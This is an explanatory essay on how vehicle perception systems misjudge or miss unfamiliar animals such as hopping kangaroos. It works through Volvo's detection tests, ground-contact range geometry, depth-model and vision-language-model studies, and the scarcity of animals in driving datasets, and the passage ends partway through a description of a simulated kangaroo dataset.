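# Unfamiliar animal motion and the failure of vehicle perception under distribution shift

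## Volvo's trouble with kangaroos, and the ideas needed to understand it

A car's perception system is the sensors and software that work out what is around the vehicle, where it is and how it moves. Automatic braking and driverless operation both depend on it. Engineers develop the system using recordings and test drives from particular places, but the car is then sold in other places, with different weather, traffic and animals. A difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

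After developing automatic braking for moose, Volvo tried to extend it to kangaroos. In June 2017 one of its engineers said that a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther from the car than it was. The story was widely repeated and changed in the retelling.

### The tests and the 2017 report

Around the start of November 2015, a team of Volvo safety engineers went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. Claims Journal published the company's announcement on 3 November in *Volvo Using Kangaroos to Combat Animal Collisions in Australia* (2015). The engineers planned to take the footage back to Sweden and use it to build a system that would brake for kangaroos at highway speed, according to CarAdvice's *Volvo developing kangaroo detection system in Australia*.

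That system was to extend City Safety, Volvo's existing braking package for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Volvo said that a radar in the grille scanned the road for moving objects and a camera in the windscreen helped establish their direction. It gave the computer's reaction time as 0.05 seconds, against about 1.2 seconds for a human driver. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in 0.05 seconds and 33 metres in 1.2 seconds. But the 0.05 seconds ran from the moment of detection, and detecting kangaroos turned out to be difficult. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, said that the Swedish research had dealt with moose, reindeer and cows, and that kangaroos were smaller and "their behaviour is more erratic".

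A month later, on 2 December 2015, Volvo Cars announced the S90 saloon, with large animal detection as a new City Safety function. In its factsheet, Volvo promised only to detect large animals that were standing on the road or moving slowly across it, side-on to the car. A kangaroo bounding across a highway is smaller than a moose and is not moving slowly. If the driver ignored the warning, the car would brake by itself and slow by up to 15 km/h. The full reduction would take a car from 100 km/h to 85 km/h, leaving it with about 72% of its original energy at impact.

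Eighteen months after the filming, David Pickett, technical manager at Volvo Australia, described two difficulties to the ABC, the Australian public broadcaster. Mogg's *Volvo's driverless-car engineers face a kangaroo conundrum* repeated both. The first was range, the distance from the vehicle to the object, because "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's farther away", and on landing it looks closer. The second was recognition, because a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves. Pickett compared this with detecting people, who vary in height and clothing. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) quoted him as saying, "We identify what a human looks like by how a human walks."

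Matthews (2017) reported that the technology used the ground as its reference point. This would explain the error, because an animal off the ground appears higher in the camera's picture, where a distant animal would normally be.

### What the popular version gets wrong

Pickett described a driver-assistance feature under development, with a human driver responsible throughout. Most readers, though, met this as a story about driverless cars, under headlines such as the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* and the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*. Volvo had no driverless car on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) quoted Kevin McCann, managing director of Volvo Australia, as telling *The Guardian*, "A driverless car does not yet exist". The company did regard the work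 as a step towards one. In remarks that the Daily Dot reprinted, McCann called it "small animal detection" and said that any company working on autonomous cars would have to do the same.

McCann expected a solution by 2020. Driverless cars have come to Australia more slowly than the industry then hoped. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reported that Tesla was still looking for federal support.

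The public evidence for the fault is an engineer's remarks to a broadcaster. Volvo published no error rates or technical account, so nobody outside the company knows how many metres off the distance estimates were, how often this happened, or which version of the software was running. Later retellings filled some of these gaps with invention or guesswork. FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) describes the system as placing a landed kangaroo closer than it really was, although Pickett's words fit a simpler reading, that the estimate returns to normal. Allianz's *The future is autonomous* misdates the tests to 2017 and attributes the fault to the animal's sudden changes of direction.

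The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), from a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, described an automated driving system that Volvo had "trained" on deer and elk. In a learned component, a computer adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the output fits a set of examples. But the step that calculated range may instead have been a few lines of trigonometry, written by an engineer who assumed that animals stand on the road. What Matthews reported about the ground fits hand-written geometry at least as well as it fits a neural network. If the step was hand-written, the error lay in the engineer's assumption, and the moose footage did not expose it.

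A network trained to estimate distance on pictures of animals with their feet on the road might come to depend on the ground in the same way. We cannot tell from the Volvo case whether networks actually do this, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other systems.

In a description of its earlier pedestrian system, Volvo Cars said that the radar measured distance and the camera identified the object. Radar calculates range from the time an echo takes to return, which does not depend on whether the animal is touching the road. If the kangaroo system divided the work in the same way, a hop should have had little effect on the range measurement. The news reports did not address this puzzle. The camera may have made its own range estimate, or the software may have discarded radar echoes that disagreed with the camera. These are guesses, and Volvo has confirmed neither.

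### How often cars hit kangaroos

Volvo said in 2015 that there were over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year on Australian roads, and the BBC reported over 16,000 in 2017. Both figures come from the National Roads and Motorists' Association (NRMA), a motoring organisation, and the gap between them suggests they are imprecise.

Recent insurance data suggest a higher number. NRMA Insurance's *Wildlife collision hotspots* counted more than 15,000 animal claims in 2025, 84% of them for kangaroos. AAMI's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* (2026) counted more than 24,000 for the same year, over 80% of them for kangaroos. In Victoria, where NRMA Insurance sells no policies, RACV members lodged 7,232 kangaroo claims (RACV, 2026). Together, the three insurers received roughly 39,000 kangaroo claims. This total excludes claims to other insurers and collisions that drivers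 did not claim for.

### From sensor to brake

The steps in a braking system show where a hopping animal can cause trouble. In Volvo Cars' outline of its pedestrian and cyclist system, the radar detects an object, the camera confirms what it is and tracks it, and the car flashes a warning and brakes if a collision is close.

The car first senses its surroundings with a camera, which provides a stream of images, and a radar, which provides echoes with a distance and a speed for each. Software then has to combine the two, a step called "data fusion". The supplier Delphi sold Volvo a single module for the XC90 that contained the radar, camera and data fusion, and advertised it for automatic braking for pedestrians, vehicles, animals and "general objects". Volvo has not said whether the kangaroo tests used this module.

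Recognition means deciding that some patch of the image is a pedestrian, a car or a moose. According to Volvo Cars' *Collision warning*, a support page for drivers, the system had to identify a person's head, arms, shoulders and legs, and their pattern of movement when walking or running. It could not detect somebody who was partly out of the camera's view. Movement was therefore part of recognition in some Volvo systems, and an odd gait could cause the car to miss a detection as well as misjudge the distance.

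Next the system needs the range, from radar, the camera or both. Software also links successive detections into a track, a record of one object's position and velocity over time. To link them, it needs a motion model, a rule that predicts where the object will be next. The simplest rule is that the object keeps its current speed and direction. The computer uses the track to project the animal's path, compares it with the car's path, and calculates the time until the car and animal meet. For an object straight ahead, that time is the range divided by the closing speed.

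The car warns or brakes only then, and even a perfect warning has limits. Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010), in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, reported that Volvo's system at the time could avoid accidents at up to 35 km/h and, in other accidents, reduce the impact speed by up to 35 km/h.

Each step uses the output of the one before, so errors carry forward. In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 40 metres from a kangaroo, which leaves 1.4 seconds. If the kangaroo is in the air and the system reads the distance as 50 metres, it calculates 1.8 seconds and may start braking 10 metres too late. The error also distorts the animal's track. If the reading jumps from 40 to 50 metres within a fifth of a second, the kangaroo appears to rush away from the car at 180 km/h, then rush back when it lands. The Drive described the Volvo fault similarly,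 saying that the kangaroo seemed to approach and retreat rapidly. A failure of recognition is worse, because if the camera must confirm the type of object before the brakes act, the car won't brake at all for an unconfirmed kangaroo, however accurate the distance reading.

### Distribution shift, and three ways an animal can be unfamiliar

A test score is an average over the cases in the test, so it holds only for a similar mixture of cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system misses 1% of moose and deer and 40% of kangaroos. Its makers would measure a miss rate of 1% on Swedish roads. In NRMA Insurance's claims, 84% of the animals are kangaroos. If the system met that mixture and missed 1% of the other animals, its miss rate would be about 34%, even though the car had not changed and the Swedish figure was correct for Sweden.

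Unfamiliarity comes in several forms that call for different remedies. The mildest is a familiar thing in new conditions, such as a moose in thick fog or a cow on red dirt with a low sun behind it. The system was trained on examples of the animal, but few that look like this one. Engineers can usually list such conditions and record them.

A system may also encounter kinds of animal that were missing from its training examples. A wombat walks across a road on four legs, much like a small cow, so its movement poses no special problem. But a system trained without wombats may fail to recognise one or mistake it for something else.

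The remaining form is novel dynamics, meaning movement that is absent or rare in the development data, whether or not the object looks familiar. A horse, for example, might roll on its back in the road or jump a barrier and land in the traffic lane. Novel dynamics can be hard to spot in advance because an engineer looking through still images may find nothing strange in any of them. A hop is an intermediate case, since a still image shows the gap between the feet and the road, but only a sequence shows the rhythm of rising and landing.

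Kangaroos combine all three. Pickett's remark about sitting, standing and moving shapes concerns a new kind of animal, and the remark about mid-hop range concerns a new way of moving. The light is often poor as well. The ACT Government, which administers the territory around Canberra, gives 5 to 10 p.m. as the peak time for crashes with kangaroos. When a system fails on a hopping kangaroo at dusk, we cannot tell from the failure alone whether the hop, the unfamiliar body or the poor light caused it. Finding out would require varying one while holding the others constant, and there is no public sign that Volvo did this.

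### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a gap in a system's abilities that its makers know about but have not measured or closed. An unknown unknown is a condition that makes the system fail and that its makers have not thought of. The distinction depends on what people know, so an unknown unknown can become a known unknown when somebody notices it, even if the system has not changed.

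Volvo expected that kangaroos might be a problem. It sent a film crew to Tidbinbilla because it knew that its work on moose might not carry over, and it had said so before the first version went on sale. The York account is therefore wrong that Volvo's designers "had not necessarily anticipated" kangaroos. But Volvo may not have foreseen the error that occurs when a kangaroo is in mid-hop. In 2015 Magnusson spoke of the animals' size and erratic behaviour, and the announcement contained nothing about them leaving the ground. Pickett's phrase in 2017, "We've noticed", sounds as if Volvo had discovered the error rather than predicted it.

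## Judging distance from one camera, and what a hop does to it

If the car was judging range with its camera, simple geometry explains the mid-hop error that Pickett described. Monocular depth estimation means working out distance from the images of a single camera. It is hard because a picture records the direction of each point but not its distance, so a small animal nearby and a large one farther off can fill the same pixels. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "ill-posed" for this reason. To get an answer in metres, a system needs some fact about the world that the picture does not contain, such as the real size of the object or the height of the camera above the road.

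### Two rules for range

Light travels in straight lines from an object through the lens to the sensor, making two triangles of the same shape, one outside the camera and one inside. Let H be the object's real height, Z its range, h its height in the image and f the camera's focal length, with h and f both in pixels. Because the triangles have the same proportions, h/f = H/Z, and so

Z = fH/h

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an animal 1.5 m tall that spans 37.5 pixels vertically in the image is 40 m away. Any error in the assumed height H causes the same proportional error in the estimated distance. If the software assumes a height of 1.5 m for a wallaby that is really 0.9 m tall and 40 m away, it will estimate the distance as nearly 67 m.

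The other rule uses the ground-contact point, the place in the image where an object appears to touch the road. Let Y be the height of the camera and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. On a flat road the contact point is Y below the camera, so the same triangles give

Z = fY/y

If a camera with the same focal length is mounted 1.3 m above the ground, an animal's feet appear 32.5 pixels below the horizon at 40 m and about 16 pixels below it at 80 m. This rule is useful because it doesn't require knowing what the object is or how big it is, so it works as well for a wombat as for a moose.

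Mobileye, a maker of camera systems for cars, described the contact rule in a patent application, *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007). The application lists the main sources of error as misplacing the object's bottom edge, misplacing the horizon, and a road that is not flat. With the camera above, an error of one pixel changes the estimated range by about 1.2 m at 40 m and about 5 m at 80 m. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, an object at 40 m appears to be at 55 m. The application proposes correcting the horizon using the point where lane markings converge, the motion of points on the road, or an inertial sensor. These corrections account for the movement of the car and the shape of the road, but not for an object that has left the road.

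### When the feet leave the road

Suppose the animal's feet are a height d above the road. They are then only Y − d below the camera, and they appear f(Y − d)/Z pixels below the horizon. Software that puts this number into the contact rule gets an apparent range Z′:

Z′ = Z × Y/(Y − d)

The ratio of apparent to true range depends only on the two heights, so a given lift produces the same percentage error at 20 m as at 100 m. The error in metres grows with distance, so it is greatest when the car still has room to brake. As d approaches Y, the feet rise to the level of the horizon and the apparent range grows without limit. Once the feet are higher than the camera, the formula gives a negative range.

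For an animal that is really 35 m away, the rule gives these ranges:

| Height of feet | Camera at 1.3 m | Camera at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 37.9 m | 36.5 m |
| 0.2 m | 41.4 m | 38.0 m |
| 0.3 m | 45.5 m | 39.8 m |
| 0.5 m | 56.9 m | 43.8 m |
| 1.0 m | 151.7 m | 58.3 m |
| 1.3 m | no finite range | 72.9 m |

A high camera, such as one at the top of a lorry's windscreen, suffers much less than one in a car.

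Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with its camera 1.3 m above the road. A kangaroo crossing ahead touches the ground at 40 m, and the rule correctly gives 40 m. After 0.2 seconds the car has covered 5 m, so the kangaroo is 35 m away, but if its feet are 0.5 m up, the rule gives 56.9 m. The estimate has grown by 16.9 m, so the kangaroo appears to be receding at 84 m/s (just over 300 km/h) when the gap is actually closing at 25 m/s. When the animal lands, the estimate returns to the true value. How a tracker responds to such a jump in estimated distance depends on its motion model.

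Much smaller lifts can also hide the car's approach. In this example, if the feet rise only about 16 cm in 0.2 seconds, the animal appears to stay 40 m away even though the car is getting closer.

### How high and how often kangaroos hop

The half-metre in the example is an assumption. Biologists have measured the timing of hops more often than the height of the feet. In *The bounce of the body in hopping, running and trotting*, Cavagna and Legramandi (2009) analysed 31 recordings of two red kangaroos, each weighing about 20 kg, hopping over a platform that measured the force of their feet. The kangaroos made 2.19 hops a second, or one every 0.46 seconds. They spent 0.088 seconds of each hop braking after landing and 0.095 seconds pushing off, which leaves about 0.27 seconds in the air, or 60% of the hop.

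A body in free flight for 0.27 seconds rises about 9 cm. The feet must go higher than that, because a kangaroo takes off with its legs stretched and folds them afterwards, but the study did not record how much higher. Even a 9 cm rise makes the contact rule overestimate the distance. If the kangaroo takes off 40 m from the car in the example, it is 36.6 m away at the top of its hop but appears to be 39.4 m away. The gap seems to close at about 5 m/s during the rise and about 45 m/s during the fall, instead of the actual 25 m/s.

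These were small kangaroos, and those on a highway may be bigger and faster. In *Postural adaptations may contribute to the unique locomotor energetics*, Thornton, Dick and colleagues (2025) filmed 16 red and grey kangaroos in a zoo. As the animals sped up, their feet spent less time on the ground while their hop rate stayed fairly steady, so they must have spent more of each hop in the air. But these kangaroos weighed at most 27 kg and chose to go no faster than 4.5 m/s. The largest kangaroos weigh up to 80 kg, and *Microstructural and Compositional Features of the Fibrous and Hyaline Cartilage*, a study of kangaroo knees, gives the average speed of a large kangaroo as 40 km/h, or 11 m/s. The 9 cm is probably an underestimate for a big animal at speed, and half a metre for the feet is possible but unmeasured.

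Cavagna and Legramandi also recorded two rams trotting. The rams took 3.31 steps a second and spent the whole of each step braking or pushing, with no measurable time in the air. If a moose trots in the same way, it nearly always has a foot on the road and the contact rule keeps working. A galloping animal does leave the ground, so the difference from hopping is one of degree. But footage of the standing or slowly moving animals that Volvo promised to detect with the S90 would hardly ever have shown the fault.

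### What could tell a hop from a distant animal

In a single image, the kangaroo at 35 m with its feet half a metre up has the same outline and position as a kangaroo 1.6 times as large standing on the road at 56.9 m. If the real animal is 1.5 m tall, the imaginary one is 2.4 m tall, and a system that recognised kangaroos and stored their usual heights could reject it. If the real animal is a 0.9 m wallaby, the imaginary one is a 1.5 m kangaroo, which is plausible. Knowing the kind of animal helps only when its members are all roughly the same size, and kangaroos vary in size much more than adult people do.

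A shadow can reveal an animal's distance during a hop because it stays on the ground. The Mobileye application already used the dark patch under a vehicle to find its bottom edge. Stein and colleagues calculated that with the sun at 45 degrees, the range error would only equal the gap between the vehicle's underside and the road. By the same reasoning, a range estimate from the shadow of a kangaroo half a metre off the ground would be wrong by at most half a metre, compared with 22 m for an estimate from its feet. The method works least well in the evening, when crashes with kangaroos peak. With the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, the shadow falls almost 6 m from the point below the animal, and after dark there may be no usable shadow.

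Other sensors don't rely on the assumption about the ground. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and measures how far an object shifts between their images. With cameras 0.3 m apart and the same focal length, the shift is 8.6 pixels at 35 m, whether or not the animal is touching the road. An error of one pixel at that distance changes the estimate by about 4 m, which is much less than the error caused by the hop. The two cameras also have to stay well aligned. Radar doesn't need a contact point either, nor does lidar, which times echoes of laser light.

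A single camera can also use a sequence of images. As an object approaches, its image grows, and the rate of growth gives the time until car and object meet, called the time to contact. If the image grows by a factor s over an interval Δt, then

time to contact = Z/v = Δt/(s − 1)

where Z is the range at the end of the interval and v the closing speed. Neither the object's size nor the camera's height appears in the calculation. In the example, the range falls from 40 to 35 m in 0.2 seconds, so the image grows by a factor of 40/35, or 1.143. The formula gives 1.4 seconds, which is correct for 35 m at 25 m/s. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, built a warning system for rear-end collisions on this principle, computing the time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

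A car keeps its shape as it approaches, whereas a kangaroo stretches at take-off and folds up in the air. If folding makes the outline 10% shorter over those 0.2 seconds, the measured growth factor falls from 1.143 to 1.029, and the calculated time to contact rises from 1.4 seconds to 7. If the outline lengthens by 10%, the calculated time falls to 0.8 seconds. Comparing the animal at the same stage of two successive hops would remove most of this error, but waiting for the next hop takes 0.46 seconds, during which the car travels more than 11 m.

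The method in the Mobileye application combines size with ground contact. It uses the contact rule over many frames to estimate the real width of the vehicle ahead, smooths that estimate, and then calculates range from the smoothed width and the width in the latest image. For a pedestrian it uses height instead, because a person's width changes as they turn. The application lists animals among the possible objects, but a hopping kangaroo changes in both width and height. The estimated width also takes a few seconds to settle, which is too long when an animal bounds out of the scrub 40 m away. If the animal is in mid-air in the first few frames, the system starts by overestimating its size and will continue to place it too far away.

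The same document describes a check that could detect a hop. The position of the bottom edge must agree with earlier frames and with changes in the size of the image. Stein and colleagues intended this to stop the edge from jumping to marks and shadows on the road. During a hop, the animal's feet move up the picture as if it were receding, while its image grows as if it were approaching, and software could detect that contradiction. This possible defence was in print ten years before Pickett spoke to the ABC. Volvo has not said whether its system included a similar check.

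*Occlusion for Free* (2026) uses a similar disagreement as a warning that a pedestrian is partly hidden. It compares a range based on the pedestrian's height in the image with one from Depth Anything V2, a neural network that estimates distance across the whole picture. Something standing in front of the pedestrian shortens the network's range while the height stays about the same, so the two ranges diverge. If the network relies on ground contact, a hop should have the opposite effect and make its range longer than the height-based one. The method depends on people being of similar height, so a single threshold would work less well for a mixture of wallabies and large kangaroos.

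### Whether trained networks depend on the ground

The rules so far are formulas written by engineers, and a trained network might work differently. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested whether one does, using MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car driven around Karlsruhe, Germany.

They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them onto empty stretches of road in other KITTI images. In one set, they changed both the car's size and its vertical position, as happens when a real car moves away. In another, they changed only its position, and in a third only its size. They varied the intended distance from one to three times the original in small steps and recorded the network's distance estimate for a flat patch around the car's lights.

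When vertical position and size changed together, MonoDepth's estimates were close to the intended distance. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed it, but they were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates stayed the same. A hop resembles the position-only change, since the animal's lowest point moves up the image while its size changes little, so the geometry above is a good guide to how MonoDepth would respond to one.

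The network also corrected only partly for camera tilt. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images to imitate a camera pointing up or down, the horizon implied by the network's depth estimates moved by about 71% of the true shift, and the estimated distance to obstacles changed as a result.

Another experiment suggests that a network can miss an unfamiliar object entirely, which is worse than misjudging its distance. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted in a dog and a fridge, neither of which was in the training data, and the resulting depth maps showed only flat road in their place. Unfamiliarity alone did not explain this, because the network detected plain triangles pasted into the same kind of scene and used their lowest point to place them. A strong edge at the bottom of the object mattered most. Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and when the researchers added a similar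 shadow under the dog and the fridge, both appeared in the depth map, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

While a hopping kangaroo is in the air, its shadow is separated from its body, or it has no shadow. On this evidence, MonoDepth might place the kangaroo too far away or fail to detect it as an obstacle. But the study covered one network trained on one dataset, and van Dijk and de Croon said they did not know whether other networks behaved the same way.

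### Newer depth models

Depth models have improved greatly since 2019, but most of the evidence on how they handle the ground is indirect. Many now build on large image networks trained without labels, such as DINO. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO's internal features and found three main groups that matter for depth: perspective lines, shadows and soft changes of light, and changes in the fineness of texture. Because shadows are only one of several cues, losing a contact shadow may harm these models less than it harmed MonoDepth. The analysis does not establish what happens when the cues conflict.

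Changing the height of the camera is a closer test. Lifting an animal by d has the same effect on the position of its feet in the image as lowering the camera by d and leaving the software unchanged. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) studies camera-based detectors trained with the camera at a single height. It derives, for a simple linear model, that the estimated depth is too large when the camera is lower than in training and too small when it is higher. It also finds that depth remains the biggest source of error at heights not used in training. The direction of the depth error agrees with the formula for a lifted animal. However, lowering the camera changes how the whole road looks, which gives a network some chance of correcting for it, whereas a hop moves only the animal.

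Standard benchmarks would barely show this problem. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 52 models that estimate depth or three-dimensional structure. On public datasets, the best single-image model's average error fell from 5.5% to 4.9% of the true distance in two years. On 30 large indoor and outdoor scenes that the team recorded itself, errors were three to four times higher, so a good score on public datasets does not fully carry over to new places.

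Neither result is strong evidence of how well a model judges the distance to a hopping animal. Before scoring, Chen and colleagues stretched and shifted each depth map to fit the true distances as well as possible, which removes errors in overall scale. They also left people and vehicles out of the scoring in their own scenes. The scores are averages over pixels, and an animal covers very few of them. With the camera used in the examples, a kangaroo 1.5 m tall and 1 m long covers about 0.06% of a high-definition frame at 35 m. If a model overestimated the kangaroo's range by 62% and everything else stayed the same, the average error would rise by about 0.04 percentage points, so the model could make the full Volvo error on every kangaroo and keep its place in the ranking.

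A direct test would show current models the same animal at the same distance, with its feet at several heights above the road. Researchers have come closer to running such a test with another kind of model.

### The same shortcut in vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked such models which of two objects was nearer to or farther from the camera. They sorted the questions in two existing benchmarks into "consistent" examples, where the farther object is higher in the image, as in most photographs, and "counter" examples, where it is lower. They set aside pairs at nearly the same height in the image.

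Counter-examples, in which the nearer object is higher in the image, made up only 10.7% of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of indoor scenes, and 10.8% in the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench. A model could therefore do well on either by assuming that higher objects are farther away. The kangaroo in mid-hop would be a counter-example if a car 45 m away appeared beside it in the image. The kangaroo's feet would be about 23 pixels below the horizon and the car's wheels about 29, so the kangaroo would be higher even though it is nearer.

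Because photographs contain many cues, Min and colleagues also built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated images of a corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. They could move an object up or down the picture without changing its distance. The table gives some of their scores as percentages, with consistent examples before counter-examples. The tunnel scores are the average probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

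| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench-3D | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 98.1 / 90.8 | 94.8 / 88.0 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 95.4 | 81.6 / 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 77.6 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after 2 million spatial examples | 60.9 / 24.0 | 62.0 / 53.8 | 64.8 / 35.3 |

Every model did worse on the counter-examples. Qwen3-VL-235B, by far the largest, scored more than 31 points lower on them in EmbSpatial-Bench. Counter-examples are so rare, though, that they lower its combined score on the sorted questions by less than 4 points. More training on spatial questions did not reliably help either. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million extra examples raised the score on consistent EmbSpatial questions but lowered it on the counter-examples.

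In the tunnel, where distance and vertical position were properly separated, the largest model's gap was only about 7 points. Some of its 31-point gap in EmbSpatial-Bench may therefore come from other differences between the two groups of pictures, such as crowded scenes or objects that are hard to make out. The small Qwen model's gap in the tunnel was almost 42 points, so it is hard to doubt that this model uses the vertical shortcut.

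In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) made vertical position and apparent size conflict with true depth, one at a time, as van Dijk and de Croon had done for MonoDepth. They tested eleven models from five families on pairs of objects, so guessing would score 50%. In computer-generated scenes where vertical position pointed to the wrong object, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.8% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B only 7.4%. When both cues agreed with depth, they scored 94.4% and 98.6%. In eight of the eleven models, misleading position hurt performance more than misleading size.

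The training pictures may explain why. Zou and Marttinen compared pairs of objects in a collection of real indoor photographs and found that the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of cases, while the larger one was nearer in only 58.1%, which makes position the better clue in ordinary pictures. The drop was smaller in real photographs than in the artificial scenes, and Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 75.0% on photographs where position was misleading.

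These questions test only whether a model can pick the nearer object, so the scores don't measure how many metres a braking system would be out. The results do suggest that a model can answer wrongly even when it holds the information needed to answer correctly. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of the two objects. In the scenes with misleading position, the classifier identified the nearer object 99.0% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the model's own answers. When they strengthened that internal signal, without retraining the model, its accuracy rose to 71.4%. The same method helped some other models less, and on real photographs with misleading position it lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 52.8% to 47.2%.

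## Recognising animals that are rare in the training data

The second difficulty Pickett described was recognition. Conventional learned detectors recognise only the kinds of object on a fixed list of labels, and the public datasets used to develop them contain very few animals.

### From an image to labelled boxes

In *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) used Faster R-CNN, a design many detectors follow, to find kangaroos. A neural network first turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where patterns such as edges occur. A smaller network slides over these maps, trying boxes of three sizes and three shapes at each position, and passes on 300 that may contain an object. The final layers then score each of these boxes for every label and adjust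 the box to fit the object.

The scores for one box add up to 1, and one of the labels is "background", for a box that contains nothing of interest. The software discards any box whose highest object score falls below a threshold.

Suppose a network must label a box around a kangaroo as car, pedestrian, cyclist or background. It might give background a score of 0.9, in which case the vehicle ignores the animal. It might give pedestrian 0.8, because an upright kangaroo is tall and narrow. Or it might give pedestrian 0.4, cyclist 0.2 and background 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would then remove the box. The pedestrian label does the least harm, since a vehicle that brakes for pedestrians may also brake for the kangaroo. With a longer list of labels, however, the network could label the kangaroo a plastic bag, and the vehicle might not brake.

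Training can make the first outcome more likely. Boxes that don't overlap a labelled object count as background, so if the training footage contains unlabelled animals, the network learns to ignore animals.

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP summarises this trade-off in one number, with 100% for a perfect detector. A detection normally counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

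This is a loose standard for a system that also uses the box to estimate range. With the camera from the earlier examples, an animal 1.5 m tall at 40 m spans 37.5 pixels, and its feet are 32.5 pixels below the horizon. A box around only the top half of the animal would just meet the standard, but its bottom edge would be almost 19 pixels too high. Using the ground-contact rule, the system would then estimate the animal's range as 95 m.

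### How many animals the driving datasets contain

*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compares the label lists of several public datasets with that of its own dataset, which was recorded in six American cities. The table combines the paper's counts with the ten standard detection classes of BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos.

| Dataset | Classes labelled | Classes scored | Animals |
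|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3 | 3 | none |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 4 | none |
| BDD100K | 10 | 10 | none |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | 787 boxes, not scored |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | at least 6,000 boxes for dogs, plus a class for other animals |

A driving dataset can include varied scenes but label few kinds of object. *BDD100K* (2018) emphasises its range of weather, times of day and types of scene, but its detection classes cover only vehicles, people, traffic lights and signs. Waymo labels vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images of its open dataset.

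The nuScenes figure of 787 animal boxes comes from *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's labels. It also lists 208,240 boxes for adult pedestrians, or about 265 for every animal box. Annotators labelled two frames a second, so 787 boxes are equivalent to about six and a half minutes of one animal in view. *nuScenes* (2019) states that the detection task excludes classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so a detector could miss every animal in the dataset without lowering its score.

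Other researchers have removed animals from the data altogether. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) left them out because of their "infrequent occurrence in driving situations". *SalienDet* (2023) also left them out, even though it was about detecting unknown objects. It treated cars and pedestrians as known, and things such as traffic cones and trailers as unknown. Animals are not rare on Australian roads, although they may well be in Boston and Singapore, where the nuScenes team drove.

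Argoverse 2 goes furthest towards including animals. It has separate labels for dogs and for other animals, listed in py123d's *Argoverse 2*, the documentation for a data-conversion tool. But when Wilson and colleagues trained a standard lidar detector on the data, it did poorly on dogs "despite significant amounts of training data". Dogs are small targets for a laser scanner. The number of boxes also overstates the variety of examples, because at ten labels a second, 6,000 boxes could come from one dog in view for ten minutes.

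Carmakers have private recordings, so these counts don't show what a car on sale can recognise. Engineers can also train detectors on ordinary photographs. Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020), in *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, took a detector trained on COCO, a general collection of 328,000 images, and tested it on dashcam videos from YouTube. It reached an AP of 79.5% for cows and 81.1% for dogs, although the researchers acknowledged that their test samples were small. The animals it could label were cats, dogs, horses, sheep, cows, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. It had no label for kangaroos, although some of the footage came from Australia.

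### Detectors for one species

Before Pickett's remarks, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi at Deakin University in Australia had trained a network to mark the pixels belonging to kangaroos. Their paper, *Kangaroo vehicle collision detection using deep semantic segmentation convolutional neural network* (2016), reported an average recall of over 93% on computer-generated test images.

Their 2018 detector also learned entirely from computer-generated images, because labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic were scarce. These were depth images, like those a stereo camera or lidar can provide, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. The team used motion capture to record kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, and transferred the movements to a three-dimensional model. They placed the animated kangaroos in four simulated road scenes, with virtual cameras about 1.5 m above the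 ground and 10 to 50 m from the animals. They generated 17,000 images this way and added noise to imitate a real sensor.

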